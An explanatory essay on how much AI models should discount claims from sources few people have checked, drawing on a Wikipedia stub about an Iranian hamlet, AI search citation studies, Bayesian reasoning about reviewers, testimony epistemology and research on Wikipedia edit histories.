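# How AI models should weigh claims from sources that few people have checked

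## What scrutiny means and how models meet unreviewed claims

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of web text, and many also search the web while they answer. Much of that text has had almost no review, including encyclopedia articles with one or two editors, personal blogs, and preprints (research papers posted before peer review). How much a model should discount a claim because few people have checked it depends partly on probability and partly on the information the model has about the source.

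Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a hamlet in south-eastern Iran. The only page about it is a two-sentence Wikipedia article that names its district and province and gives its population at the 2006 census as 27, in five families. One person wrote the article years ago, and nobody has revised it since. Short articles like this are common on Wikipedia. A single editor, known as Lugnuts, created over 93,000 articles, most of them stubs (very short entries), according to The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. The chatbot could state the population as plain fact, state it with a warning, or decline to answer.

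### Scrutiny, popularity, reliability and truth

Scrutiny is the amount of independent, competent checking that a claim has received. The hamlet's article has had very little, presumably just its author's look at a census table. Researchers often use contributor count, the number of distinct people who have edited a page, as a rough measure of scrutiny, because Wikipedia publishes its edit records and nobody records who checked what. The count can overstate or understate scrutiny. Ten editors may each fix a comma without looking at the population figure, and a reader who confirms the figure against the census will usually close the page without editing it.

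A page can be very popular, whether measured by how many people see it or by how widely it has spread, and still receive little scrutiny. In 2025 the Wikipedia article with the most language versions, 335, was about David Woodard, a relatively obscure artist. The Signpost (2025) reported that one account had created many of these versions, and traced the spread to what its writer thought might be the largest self-promotion operation in Wikipedia's history, involving as many as 200 accounts over more than a decade. Someone who judged scrutiny by the number of languages, or even the number of accounts, would have wrongly concluded that Woodard was one of the most closely examined subjects on the site.

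Source reliability is the share of a source's claims that are true. It describes a source over many claims, so it doesn't settle whether any one of them is true, and the hamlet's article shows how two claims on the same page can come apart. The population figure and the word "village" would both go back to the census, but the Iranian census lists places under the term *ābādī*, which is broader than "village". As Encyclopaedia Iranica's *ĀBĀDĪ* explains, the official usage also takes in farm areas and non-agricultural sites, such as teahouses, mines and railroad stations. The 1973 agricultural census counted about 59,000 villages under the term and about 24,000 other places. An editor who turned every row of such a table into an article about a "village" could copy each population correctly and still get the description wrong for more than a quarter of them. (About 23 percent of the places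 had no residents at all, so a recorded population of 27 makes "village" likelier, though a farm can have residents too.)

A source that few people have checked is not necessarily unreliable. Checking removes errors and gives outsiders a reason for confidence. An unchecked page lacks that reason, but it is less accurate than it would have been after checking only if it contained an error. A careful author with no readers can be right about everything, though a stranger would have no easy way to tell.

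### The training route

The hamlet's article can influence a model's answer through training. Developers train a model on a vast number of documents by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. What the model can then state without looking anything up is its parametric knowledge. Each document changes the same shared weights rather than being stored separately, and nothing in ordinary training links a fact to the page it came from.

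The standard pre-training procedure, which *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) uses as its baseline, puts only a start-of-sequence marker before each document. The model sees no address, date or author unless the document's text includes one. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) contrasts models, which "process all content as equivalent samples", with human readers, who adjust to the source of what they read. Its example is Tim Cook, the head of Apple at the time, about whom the web has both biographies and the joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore".

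Developers could keep more information about where each document came from. Most training collections derive from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, and the page addresses are readily available in many of them. An address can reveal the country, region and outlet, but *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text, points out that this information is lost when developers reduce a collection to plain text. The website's name can also help a model learn. When Gao and colleagues put it in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training, a model with 1.6 billion weights matched the average test score of a conventionally trained one while using 33 percent less data.

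This labeling would not have helped much with the hamlet, though. In the main experiments, the label was the name of the whole site, such as en.wikipedia.org, so a stub with one editor would get the same label as the most heavily reviewed article in the encyclopedia. A model trained this way might learn what Wikipedia articles tend to be like, but it would have no information about how many people had looked at this one.

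"No source attached" also slightly overstates the case for ordinary models. Gao and colleagues found that putting Wikipedia's address at the start of a prompt made even the conventionally trained model write less toxic text, so that model had learned some association between the address and a manner of writing. But that association is much less specific than a record of where one population figure came from.

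An outsider also can't easily recover that record afterwards. According to *NanoKnow* (2026), finding where in the training data a model learned something remains an open research question. Simple tests make the task look easier than it is. *DataDignity* (2026), a study of methods for tracing answers to training documents, attributes this to surface overlap. When the question, the answer and the source share a rare name, plain word matching can find the document, but this doesn't show that the method would work elsewhere. By that reasoning, the hamlet is one of the easy cases, because hardly any other page contains its name. A claim learned from one blog post about a common illness would be much harder to trace. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to build in the link from the start by training models to cite the training document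 behind an answer.

Obscure subjects pose a further problem because models struggle to recall facts that occur rarely in their training data, as the *NanoKnow* experiments confirmed. A model may be unable to recall a population figure that appeared on one page, and if it answers anyway, it will guess. The user then sees a number with no source and cannot tell from it whether the model remembered it or made it up.

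### The retrieval route

For a question like this one, the more likely route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system turns the user's question into a search query and fetches matching documents. It may reorder (rerank) them before adding their text to the model's input along with the question. The model writes its answer from that text, often with links. Because the input includes the article, the model's weights don't need to contain anything about the hamlet.

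Retrieval preserves more about the source than training does, but less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for the tool that lets Claude models search the web, includes an example in which Claude looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The result consists of an address, a title, the page's content in encrypted form and a page date. The date is optional in Anthropic's code library. For developers who supply documents from their own collections, Anthropic's *Search results* requires an address or other identifier, a title and the text. An author's name is included only if the text contains one, and Wikipedia articles have no bylines. None of these formats has a field for how many people have edited or checked a page.

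In the hamlet's case, the model receives a two-sentence stub under the address of one of the best-known websites in the world. If the model gives the stub more weight because of that address, it is relying on a reputation based on other articles.

Studies suggest that AI search often retrieves less prominent sites than ordinary search does. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, put 11,500 queries to three Google products in December 2025: ordinary search, the AI Overview that appears above the ordinary results, and the chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They looked up each cited site in Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity. The first source listed came from the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7 percent of queries in ordinary search, 40.0 percent in AI Overviews and 32.6 percent in Gemini. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*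 (2025) found a smaller difference in the same direction across several companies' products. In ordinary results, 89 percent of the sites ranked among the million most visited, compared with 81 to 86 percent for the AI systems. One of the OpenAI systems was a partial exception, because the typical site it cited ranked higher than the typical site in ordinary search.

The citations are also spread across many sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited four AI search engines and found that between 72 and 88 percent of the domains each engine cited appeared no more than twice. The 25 most-cited domains supplied less than a third of each engine's citations, so a short list of approved websites would cover only part of what these systems read. The rarely cited sites aren't necessarily obscure, since a well-known specialist site would also appear only twice if only two questions touched its subject.

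Grossman and colleagues take their result to suggest that ordinary search puts more weight on reputability and popularity. The popularity claim is well supported, but the measurement is a poor guide to scrutiny because Tranco ranks whole sites. The hamlet's article would count as a source from a top site, and a carefully refereed paper on a small society's website would count as a fringe one. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that the share of ChatGPT search answers with Wikipedia as a source ranged from 35 percent for business to 74 percent for music. Ordinary Google results included Wikipedia even more often, but they offer nine or ten links per query, while ChatGPT's search cited a median of three sources. The amount of checking behind a Wikipedia article matters a good deal when it is one of only three sources.

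### How Wikipedia checks its articles

Wikipedia is the best-recorded case of scrutiny because so much of its reviewing happens in public. Every article has a revision history, which lists each saved version and the account that saved it. Editors can add an article to their watchlist, a personal feed of changes, and they argue over its content on its talk page. But this reviewing happens only if somebody takes an interest. The hamlet's article would have one entry in its history and quite possibly an empty talk page, and its author may be the only person watching it.

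In new-page patrol, Wikipedia volunteers go through new articles and mark acceptable ones as patrolled. It is the one check that doesn't depend on an interested reader. Any registered user could once do this, qualified or not, but by 2018, according to an article in The Signpost, only authorised reviewers could. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's new pages patrol page says that there are 1,668 patrollers, including administrators, and that external search engines do not index a new page until someone has patrolled it.

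That barrier lifts after 90 days, according to Wikipedia's page on controlling search engine indexing, even if nobody has patrolled the article. The hamlet's article could therefore have become open to search engines through age alone. An article marked "patrolled" may not have been checked by a second person either. Under the rules in an old version of Wikipedia's *New pages patrol/patrolled pages*, the software automatically applied the mark to anything that an administrator or a bot had created.

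Wikipedia editors also grade articles. *Feature Analysis for Assessing the Quality of Wikipedia Articles through Supervised Classification* (Bassani and Viviani, 2018) describes seven classes, from highest to lowest: Featured Article, A, Good Article, B, C, Start and Stub. Groups of volunteers with a shared interest, called WikiProjects, organise the grading and apply their own variants of the criteria, and any contributor may take part. An article is a Stub if it gives only a very basic description of its subject or if its quality is very low. A correct two-sentence entry on a hamlet could therefore share the label with a muddled entry on a major war, although the two conditions matter differently when deciding whether to believe an article.

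Volunteers can't keep up with everything on Wikipedia. Bassani and Viviani report that in August 2018 the English edition had 5.7 million articles and about 1,200 administrators. It gained 650 articles a day, and editors made more than three million changes a month to existing ones, or about 2,500 per administrator. Ordinary editors help, but they choose what to look at, and few choose articles about hamlets.

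Some of this record could reach an AI system along with the text. Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial data service of the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, attaches what it calls credibility signals to every article it delivers. In its example, the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, the signals include the latest editor's edit count (1,632), that editor's user groups, and a score of 0.72 for the risk that someone will undo the latest edit. Another free tool, XTools' *Page API*, lists an article's most active editors on request.

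These signals need careful reading. In another of the service's examples, the latest editor has made more than 3.6 million edits, but it is a bot that had just reformatted an archive link. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* says that the signals are not judgements of accuracy, truth or quality. They can help a system estimate how much attention an article has had, which an address and a title cannot do.

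### Believing too much and discounting too much

A model can accept claims from such a page too readily. On the day of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, but before the fight began, Grossman and colleagues searched Google for the winner. The AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, which made the answer look well supported, but the only one that supported the claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

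The opposite mistake is to discount such claims too much. If the hamlet did have 27 residents in 2006, a chatbot that requires a second independent source will withhold a correct answer, perhaps indefinitely, because nobody is likely to write a second page. Another website with the same number would help only if its owner took it from the census rather than Wikipedia. This mistake mostly affects subjects that few people write about, and it is hard to notice. People share screenshots of a false boxing result, but a user who gets no answer about a hamlet usually can't learn that a correct one was available.

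If a model discounts all little-checked pages equally, it will believe fewer false claims but reject more true ones. To reduce both mistakes, it needs some way to tell accurate little-checked pages from inaccurate ones. If it can't do that, it needs an estimate of how often pages of the same kind are right, from which it can calculate a discount using probability theory.

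## Theory: how much to discount a claim that few people have checked

The discount depends first on the prior error rate, which is how often similar claims are wrong before anyone reviews them. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten factual claims in new Wikipedia stubs is false, that each later reviewer has a 5 percent chance of spotting and removing a false claim, and that reviewers never remove a true one. Out of 1,000 new claims, 100 are false and 900 are true. A false claim gets past ten reviewers with a probability of 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so about 60 false claims remain alongside the 900 true ones. A remaining claim picked at random has a 6.2 percent chance of being false.

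In general, with a prior error rate p, n independent reviewers and a detection chance d for each of them, the chance that a surviving claim is false is

p(1 − d)ⁿ / (p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p)

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The evidence is that the claim is still on the page. The probability that the claim is false stays at the initial 10 percent with no reviewers and falls to about 0.07 percent with 100.

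So the formula contains no extra penalty for being unreviewed. If the hamlet's population figure comes from a class of claims that are right nine times out of ten, it is 90 percent likely to be right with no reviewers, and ten reviewers would only raise that to about 94 percent. The author's care can matter much more. An unreviewed claim from someone who gets 2 percent of claims wrong is more likely to be right than a claim from someone who gets 20 percent wrong, even after ten people have reviewed the second author's page. Those ten reviewers only lower the chance that the second claim is wrong to 13 percent, and it would take 49 to lower it to 2 percent.

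The philosopher Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, considered a much worse case, in which editors delete every claim that seems implausible. He assumed that their sense of plausibility is good enough to accept every true claim and reject 95 percent of false ones. If nine in ten of the original claims are false, about one in three of the remaining claims will still be false. A reader who sees only the remaining claims can't tell how many of the original ones were false, because everything left looks plausible.

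Magnus also points out that editors may delete true claims that seem counterintuitive. If they delete true claims as often as false ones, the error rate stays at 10 percent no matter how many people review the page.

The number n is also harder to find than it looks, because it counts only the people who have examined this claim since someone added it. A careful editor who worked on the page before then doesn't count.

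### Reviewers who miss the same errors

The 0.07 percent figure generously assumes that every error is detectable and that reviewers fail independently. Many errors on obscure pages are undetectable to an ordinary reader. If whoever wrote the hamlet's page copied the population from the wrong row of the census table, the number would look just like a correct one. If half of all errors are like this, 5.3 percent of the claims that survive 100 reviewers are still false, and adding more reviewers would barely lower that figure. One person who compared the page with the census table could catch an error that all of those reviewers would miss.

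Reviewers can also share blind spots, because they have read the same books or find the same things plausible. This makes the average of their judgements less precise. If the judgements of n people have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. When r is 0.1, 100 reviewers are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and adding more reviewers can never raise that number above 10.

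That rule describes averages, but a false claim survives only if every reviewer misses the error, so putting 9 into the survival formula gives the wrong answer, 6.5 percent. The chance that they all miss it depends on how detectability varies from one error to the next. If detectability follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with the same 5 percent average and a correlation of 0.1, then 3.4 percent of the claims that survive 100 reviewers are false. That is lower than 6.5 percent but about fifty times the figure for independent reviewers.

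| Assumption | No reviewers | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent reviewers, all errors detectable | 10% | 6.2% | 0.07% |
| Half of all errors undetectable | 10% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Detectability varies, correlation of 0.1 | 10% | 7.2% | 3.4% |

The assumptions greatly affect how far one should trust a heavily reviewed page, but they have much less effect on the gap between a page with no reviewers and a page with ten, which is between two and four percentage points in every row. Most of the uncertainty about the hamlet comes from the prior error rate, so modelling its lack of reviewers more carefully wouldn't help much.

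### Counting and weighting sources

A system can count how many sources assert a claim, rather than how many people left it unchallenged. The classic result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose independently between two answers, and each is more likely than not to be right, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 3 is right 65 percent of the time, in a group of 11 about 75 percent, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority in the group of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

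Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, doubted that the wisdom of crowds, a common explanation for Wikipedia's accuracy, was a sufficient one. One of his examples of a wise crowd is the studio audience of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, which picks the right answer about 91 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for the friend whom a contestant phones. The audience members all answer the same question separately, and the producers count their votes. On Wikipedia, only a few of the many contributors work on any one article, and they edit one after another, so in a sense the article gives the view of whoever edited it last. When contributors disagree, they try to reach consensus on the talk page, which can suppress the independent dissent that makes a crowd wise. This objection is strongest for stubs. If only one person has written a stub, there is no crowd,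 and a reader who leaves it unedited has not confirmed its claims.

The theorem is more useful for comparing separate pages, because each page gives an answer. The pages won't be equally reliable, so their votes shouldn't count equally. Suppose two answers are equally likely at the start. A source that is right with probability q multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by q/(1 − q). If the sources are independent, these factors multiply together, so their logarithms add. The best weighted majority vote therefore gives each source a weight of log(q/(1 − q)), its log-odds of being right.

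With natural logarithms, a source that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of 0.41. The better source narrowly outweighs five of the weaker ones, with odds of 54 to 46 in its favour, but six of them outweigh it. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero. One that is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so its support for one answer counts in favour of the other.

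These results assume that the sources are independent. If the six weaker sources copied from one page, they should count as one source, and the better source is then 86 percent likely to be right instead of 44 percent. Methods for weighing sources therefore need to account for both copying and reliability.

Independent agreement is also worth more than the two-answer setting suggests when there are many ways to be wrong. If two independent sources, each right 60 percent of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the probability that they are right is 69 percent. If they agree on a population figure instead, and an error could have produced any of 100 equally likely wrong numbers, the probability is 99.6 percent, because two independent mistakes would rarely land on the same number. But copying also produces identical numbers, so a second page with the hamlet's figure would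 be excellent corroboration if it got the figure independently, and none if it copied it.

### Sources with short records

To weigh a source's claims, a model has to estimate how reliable the source is, but little-known sources usually have short records. A blog whose only checked claim was true has a perfect score, yet few people would trust it more than a reference site that was right 90 times out of 100. Shrinkage is a statistical method that makes this intuition precise.

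One common method starts from a beta distribution that describes the reliability of similar sources. Starting from Beta(6,4), which has an average of 0.60, is equivalent to giving every source an imaginary record of six right answers and four wrong ones, then adding its real record. A blog that was right the one time it was checked then has 7 right out of 11, or 0.64, which is only slightly above the average. A reference site that was right in 90 of 100 checks has 96 out of 110, or 0.87, and this estimate comes mostly from its own record.

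How strongly to shrink depends on how much sources in the class differ from one another. Wikipedia articles vary widely in accuracy. In 2005 the journal *Nature* had experts review science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. Magnus calculated from the published data that Wikipedia averaged 3.9 errors per article with a standard deviation of 3.5, compared with 3.0 and 2.4 for Britannica. Wikipedia had more articles with no errors, but also two that were worse than Britannica's worst. The more an encyclopedia's articles vary, the less well its average predicts the accuracy of any one article, and the more a system should rely on evidence about that article.

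Magnus takes the variation as a reason not to treat Wikipedia as one source. He argues that its entries are too broad a class, more like everything people say in the city of New York than like the contents of the *New York Times*. Fallis suggested measuring reliability by subject area. Magnus was less hopeful, because articles change and neighbouring articles can have different contributors. When he asked people to compare philosophy entries without knowing which encyclopedia they came from, one described Wikipedia's entry on bioethics as partly "pure axe-grinding", while another found the entry on phenomenology exemplary. A system that shrank its ratings of both towards an average for philosophy would overrate the bioethics entry and underrate the one on phenomenology. It would still do better than a system that treated them as average web pages, at least if philosophy entries resemble one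 another more than they resemble the rest of the web.

Shrinkage yields both an average and a spread for a source's accuracy. The spread matters for some decisions, but only the average matters for judging a single claim. If one source is known to be right 60 percent of the time, and another is equally likely to be careful (right 90 percent of the time) or careless (right 30 percent of the time), the next claim from either has a 60 percent chance of being true. A chatbot would be wrong to discount the second source further merely because that source's accuracy is less certain.

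Whether a source is worth investigating depends on the spread. Suppose accepting a true claim gains one point, accepting a false one loses two, and rejecting a claim scores nothing. At 60 percent, accepting loses 0.2 points on average, so a system with no further information should reject claims from both sources. Investigation can't change that decision for the source that is always at 60 percent, but it can for the uncertain one, which has an even chance of being the careful kind, whose claims are worth 0.7 points each. If the system expects to meet 100 more of that source's claims, finding out which kind it is gains 35 points on average. A prolific stub author is a good candidate for investigation, since checking a sample of the author's articles would improve the estimate for thousands of others.

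The value of checking the claim itself, by looking up the figure of 27 in the census, depends on how likely the figure is to be wrong and how serious an error would be, not on the spread.

### When silence is evidence

In the survival formula, the absence of a correction counts in a claim's favour only if somebody would have made one. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has analysed reasoning of the form "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* lists his five conditions for such reasoning to produce knowledge. Somebody must be disposed to report on such matters, and must reliably uncover and publish them. Enough time must have passed for a report to appear. The person reasoning this way must have heard nothing, and must be placed so that a report would have reached them. A New Yorker who overhears that Canada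 has declared war on the United States can safely dismiss the rumour on these grounds.

An error in the hamlet's article fails this test at the first step, because probably nobody regularly checks the populations of Iranian hamlets. So although plenty of time has passed and anyone who opened the page would see a correction, ten years without one are hardly better evidence that the article is right than ten minutes.

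A claim can also become less likely to be true because no other source repeats it, but how much less depends on the subject. Suppose two claims each appear on only one page, and each would otherwise be 90 percent likely to be true. One gives a hamlet's population, and the other reports that an earthquake destroyed a large city last week. The chance that no other source would mention the earthquake is perhaps 1 percent if it happened and nearly 100 percent if it didn't. By Bayes' theorem, the report's chance of being true falls from 90 percent to about 8 percent. Other sources are about equally likely to omit the hamlet's population whether the figure is right or wrong, so its chance of being true stays at about 90 percent. A system that applied the same penalty to all uncorroborated claims would be far too lenient with the earthquake report or far too harsh on the population figure.

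Logic textbooks often list "nobody has shown otherwise" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) gives a probabilistic account on which some of these arguments are legitimate and the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) reaches a compatible view from Goldberg's account. On this view, if a source supplies evidence for a claim when and only when the claim is true, in a high proportion of cases, then the absence of evidence for the claim can justify believing that it is false.

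Coverage of that quality is less common than people assume. In a newspaper article, *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg recalls telling a friend about the large fall in extreme world poverty over the previous two decades. The friend denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it. The fall had happened but had attracted little news coverage. Goldberg contrasts this with a collapse of the Eiffel Tower, which everyone would hear about.

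In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) defends a related principle for science, that a good objection to an expert consensus would have received a proper answer by now. He thinks this principle protects the broad outlines of what the public believes about important matters, but not beliefs about esoteric subjects or fine details. If a video dates the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini to about 2500 BCE, rather than the late seventeenth century BCE, Levy says he couldn't dismiss it just because he hadn't heard of the change, since the media might well not have reported it. The same goes for a video that shifts the ends of the accepted range for climate sensitivity by a few hundredths of a degree, because a revision that small doesn't get much coverage, even though climate change does.

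The gaps in coverage also follow a pattern. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources* describes a white worker in 1980s Detroit who hears that the police routinely stop Black drivers in a colleague's neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. He rejects the claim because he thinks his newspaper would have reported it. In the example, the claim is true, and he hasn't read about it because of racial injustice. Discounting every claim that established outlets haven't confirmed would repeat his mistake systematically and always harm the same people.

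Goldberg's last condition, that a report would have reached the person, poses a further difficulty for AI search. A chatbot that reads a handful of retrieved pages can establish only that those pages contain no report. It should treat that absence as evidence only if its search would probably have found any report that existed.

### Magnus and Fallis on trusting Wikipedia

Readers don't usually calculate any of this. Magnus identified five ways they assess a claim on an ordinary website, and he argued that all five work less well on Wikipedia, to some degree. Fallis had already replied to an earlier version of the argument.

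Readers can rely on the authority of the source. Fallis says that people trust an encyclopedia because they trust the process that produces it, rarely because they know who wrote an entry, and that Wikipedia's process seems fairly reliable. Magnus agrees that the missing bylines are irrelevant, but he thinks Wikipedia's quality varies too much for readers to trust it as a whole.

Readers can also judge a source by its writing and by how plausible its content is. On Wikipedia, other editors have often already fixed the spelling and deleted the wild claims, so these warning signs disappear while subtler errors stay. Fallis answers that studies have found no correlation between spelling mistakes and inaccuracy, so readers lose little when editors fix the spelling. He concedes that some readers lose a useful clue when editors remove implausible claims, but points out that others would have believed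 those claims. Magnus replies that this shows at most that Wikipedia is good on balance, which doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe a particular sentence.

Another common method is to test a page on facts one already knows, but Magnus's objection is hard to answer. The facts that one reader can check are mostly facts that other readers can check, so somebody will have corrected them already. A page can therefore be right about everything familiar and still be wrong about the rest. The problem is worse for language models. What a model recalls well is mostly what many web pages repeat, so almost any page on the subject would match what the model already knows.

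Finally, readers can compare several sites, but this doesn't help if the sites have copied Wikipedia. Fallis thinks a word-for-word copy is fairly easy to recognise. But Magnus points out that articles change, so a page copied from one a year ago may still make many of the same claims without looking like a copy.

Much of this applies least to pages that few people have edited. Nobody has tidied the hamlet's article, so if its author was careless, the signs are still there, as they would be on a personal website. But two sentences give a reader little evidence. A longer article by a single author would be easier to judge, and in that respect may be easier than one by fifty.

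Fallis accepts that editors check obscure entries less often, but argues that errors in them can also do less harm because few people read them. This is right about the total harm, but having few readers doesn't reduce the harm to someone who does read the entry. The argument also assumes that people have to visit the page to encounter the error. Once a chatbot can repeat a claim or a training dataset can include it, the number of visitors no longer limits how many people an error can reach.

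### Default trust and independent grounds

An older disagreement about testimony, the philosophers' term for learning things from what other people say, underlies these ones. One view is that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, as long as nothing counts against the speaker or the claim. The opposing view, reductionism, is that the hearer needs independent grounds for thinking the speaker reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* isolates the problem with a simple case, in which one speaker utters a single sentence that no one else corroborates. The hamlet's population figure is close to such a case.

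The main argument for default trust is that people could know very little without it. Nobody remembers their own birth, and few have checked the reliability of whoever told them the date. The main argument against it is that it permits gullibility. Patrizio illustrates this with Fred, who believes everything he is told, regardless of source or circumstances. Fred seems unjustified even when he is right, because his policy has no safeguard against false testimony. Defenders of default trust can reply that, unlike Fred, they stop believing when they notice a warning sign. This reply is weaker the more often false claims come without warning signs, as a misread census row does.

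Anonymity further weakens the case for trusting a claim by default. In *Anonymous Assertions*, Goldberg argues that an anonymous statement doesn't carry the same promise of authority as an ordinary one, partly because there are few ways to hold the speaker responsible. Wikipedia accounts fall between anonymous and named sources. Their names may be false, but as Fallis notes, a reader can look up everything an account has contributed.

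Both sides need a value for p in the survival formula. To trust by default is to assume that p is low until something suggests otherwise. That may be reasonable between neighbours, who will meet again and can blame each other for a lie. It is much less reasonable as a fixed rule for software that reads the open web, because anyone who learns of the rule can write pages to exploit it, and p will then rise. Requiring independent grounds suits such software better, but not if it means requiring evidence about each author. For most little-checked pages there isn't any, and with the numbers used earlier, a system that required it would reject 900 true claims to avoid 100 false ones. Evidence about the kind of page is much easier to get. Checking a sample of short articles based on the same census against the census itself would supply the grounds that reductionists ask for, without anyone investigating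 the hamlet article's author.

An AI system can partly believe a claim, although much of the philosophical debate is about whether to believe a speaker or not. Fallis observes that even fairly unreliable sources can be useful to people who trust them the right amount, because a claim can raise one's confidence without settling the question. He also holds that the reliability people should demand depends on what they want the information for. A 90 percent chance that a hamlet's population is 27 is good enough for someone who is curious about the place, but someone planning its water supply should check the census.

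## Edit-history studies: do more contributors make a Wikipedia article better?

The survival formula assumes that extra reviewers remove errors. Wikipedia's edit records allow a partial test, because researchers can count each article's contributors and check whether articles with more of them are better. They generally are, but most of these studies measure quality by Wikipedia's own grades, or by software that predicts the grades. A high grade requires an article to be thorough and well organised as well as accurate, and a stub would get the same grade whether or not it gave the hamlet's population correctly.

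### Featured articles have more editors

Wilkinson and Huberman (2008), in *Assessing the value of cooperation in Wikipedia*, analysed the 50 million non-bot edits made to 1.48 million English articles by November 2006. They compared the 1,211 featured articles (the highest grade) with the rest.

A raw comparison would be misleading, because featured articles tend to cover popular subjects and older articles have had more time to collect edits. Wilkinson and Huberman allowed for popularity by comparing articles with the same PageRank, Google's score for a page's prominence on the web, and by discounting edits made while an article was on Wikipedia's front page. They allowed for age by taking the logarithm of each article's edit count, subtracting the average for articles of that age and dividing by the standard deviation. Featured articles had more edits and more distinct editors at every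 level of PageRank but one, and that exception disappeared after the adjustment for age. The study left out articles with a PageRank of zero, so the result may not extend to pages as obscure as the hamlet's.

They also found that "edits beget edits". On average, an article receives new edits in proportion to the number it already has, with a good deal of random variation. Two equally good articles of the same age can therefore end up with very different numbers of edits by chance.

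Yasseri and Kertész (2012), in *Value production in a collaborative environment*, counted the editors of each Wikipedia article. Most articles had only a few editors, while a small number had around 10,000. Among 3,122 featured articles, none had fewer than 5 editors and the most common number was about 22. They suggested that this number might be optimal for acceptable quality.

The peak at 22 doesn't support that suggestion, because it depends on how many articles have each number of editors. Suppose 100,000 articles have about 22 editors each, and 100 of them are featured, while 1,000 articles have about 500 editors each, and 20 of them are featured. Featured articles with 22 editors would outnumber those with 500 by five to one, but an article with 500 editors would be 20 times as likely to be featured. The minimum of five is also hard to interpret, because an article becomes featured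 only after somebody nominates it and others review it, and some of those people will probably edit it along the way.

### Whether too many editors make an article worse

A new contributor brings knowledge and effort, but also gives everyone else more changes to read and respond to. In *Collaborative Development in Wikipedia*, Kane and Ransbotham (2012) predicted that the added work of coordinating would eventually outweigh the gains, so quality would rise and then fall, following an inverted U, as the number of contributors grew. Similarly, adding people to a late software project can delay it further.

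They tested the prediction on 16,068 medical articles with 40,479 contributors. They measured quality by the grade that volunteers in Wikipedia's medicine project gave each article on a seven-step scale. As a check, two fourth-year medical students rated 120 of the articles, and their reconciled ratings agreed with the project's 90 percent of the time. With length, age, daily views and several other features held constant, the number of contributors had a positive coefficient (0.269) and its square had a negative one (−0.186), as an inverted U requires.

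This is good evidence that the gains shrink, but weaker evidence that quality ever falls, because a curve that rises quickly and then levels off can also produce a negative squared term. Telling the two apart requires knowing where the curve turns and how many articles lie beyond that point, and Kane and Ransbotham don't give the turning point as a number of contributors. In a second analysis, which measured quality by page views, they compared the inverted U with a logarithmic curve, which flattens but never falls. The inverted U fitted only slightly better.

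The number of contributors also did little to help predict an article's grade. When Kane and Ransbotham added it to their model, along with two measures of what else the contributors had worked on, the share of variation explained (by pseudo-R², a rough measure) rose only from 36.7 to 37.3 percent. That probably understates the contributors' effect, since they also write the text and add the references that the model held constant.

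The disagreement over articles with many contributors hardly matters for little-checked pages. For a page with one editor, both curve shapes predict that more contributors would help.

### Popularity, status and the size of the subject

The correlation could arise even if extra editors did nothing for quality, because good articles attract editors. In a second analysis, Kane and Ransbotham followed articles month by month from December 2007 to June 2009. They found that more contributors led to more views, which in turn led to more contributors, although this loop weakened as articles aged. Wilkinson and Huberman also thought that causation probably ran both ways, and that researchers were unlikely to separate the two directions using aggregate data.

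Among the articles with the most editors, the number of editors mostly reflects how much attention the subject gets. *Ecology in the digital world of Wikipedia* (Ogushi, Kertész and colleagues, 2021) ranked articles by how many of the site's 1,000 most active editors had worked on them. Seven of the top ten were among Wikipedia's most viewed articles. Of those seven, six were on Wikipedia's list of controversial subjects and only two were featured articles.

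Featured status can itself raise the count. Ogushi and colleagues point out that editors may proofread an article before its nomination, and that the label may then make the article more popular or more controversial. Wilkinson and Huberman's adjustment for time on the front page removes only part of this effect.

Ogushi and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for who the editors are. An edit counts for less if its editor has worked on a huge number of articles, especially low-scoring ones, because such people mostly do maintenance. Article and editor scores depend on each other, so a computer recalculates both until they stop changing. This measure picked out featured articles better than a simple count of editors or edits. But the main analysis covered only articles that at least ten of those very active editors had worked on, which rules out almost any stub.

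Some subjects also need very little work. *A simple model of edit activity in Wikipedia* (Shimada, Ogushi and colleagues, 2023) gives each simulated article a maximum quality, which is low for subjects such as a small, unimportant village. Each improvement closes a fixed share of the gap between the article's current quality and the highest quality that the editor and the subject allow. Once the gap has closed, further editors have nothing to add. This is an assumption of the model rather than a finding, but it fits the hamlet's article well, and that article may have been complete on the day it appeared if its author copied the census correctly.

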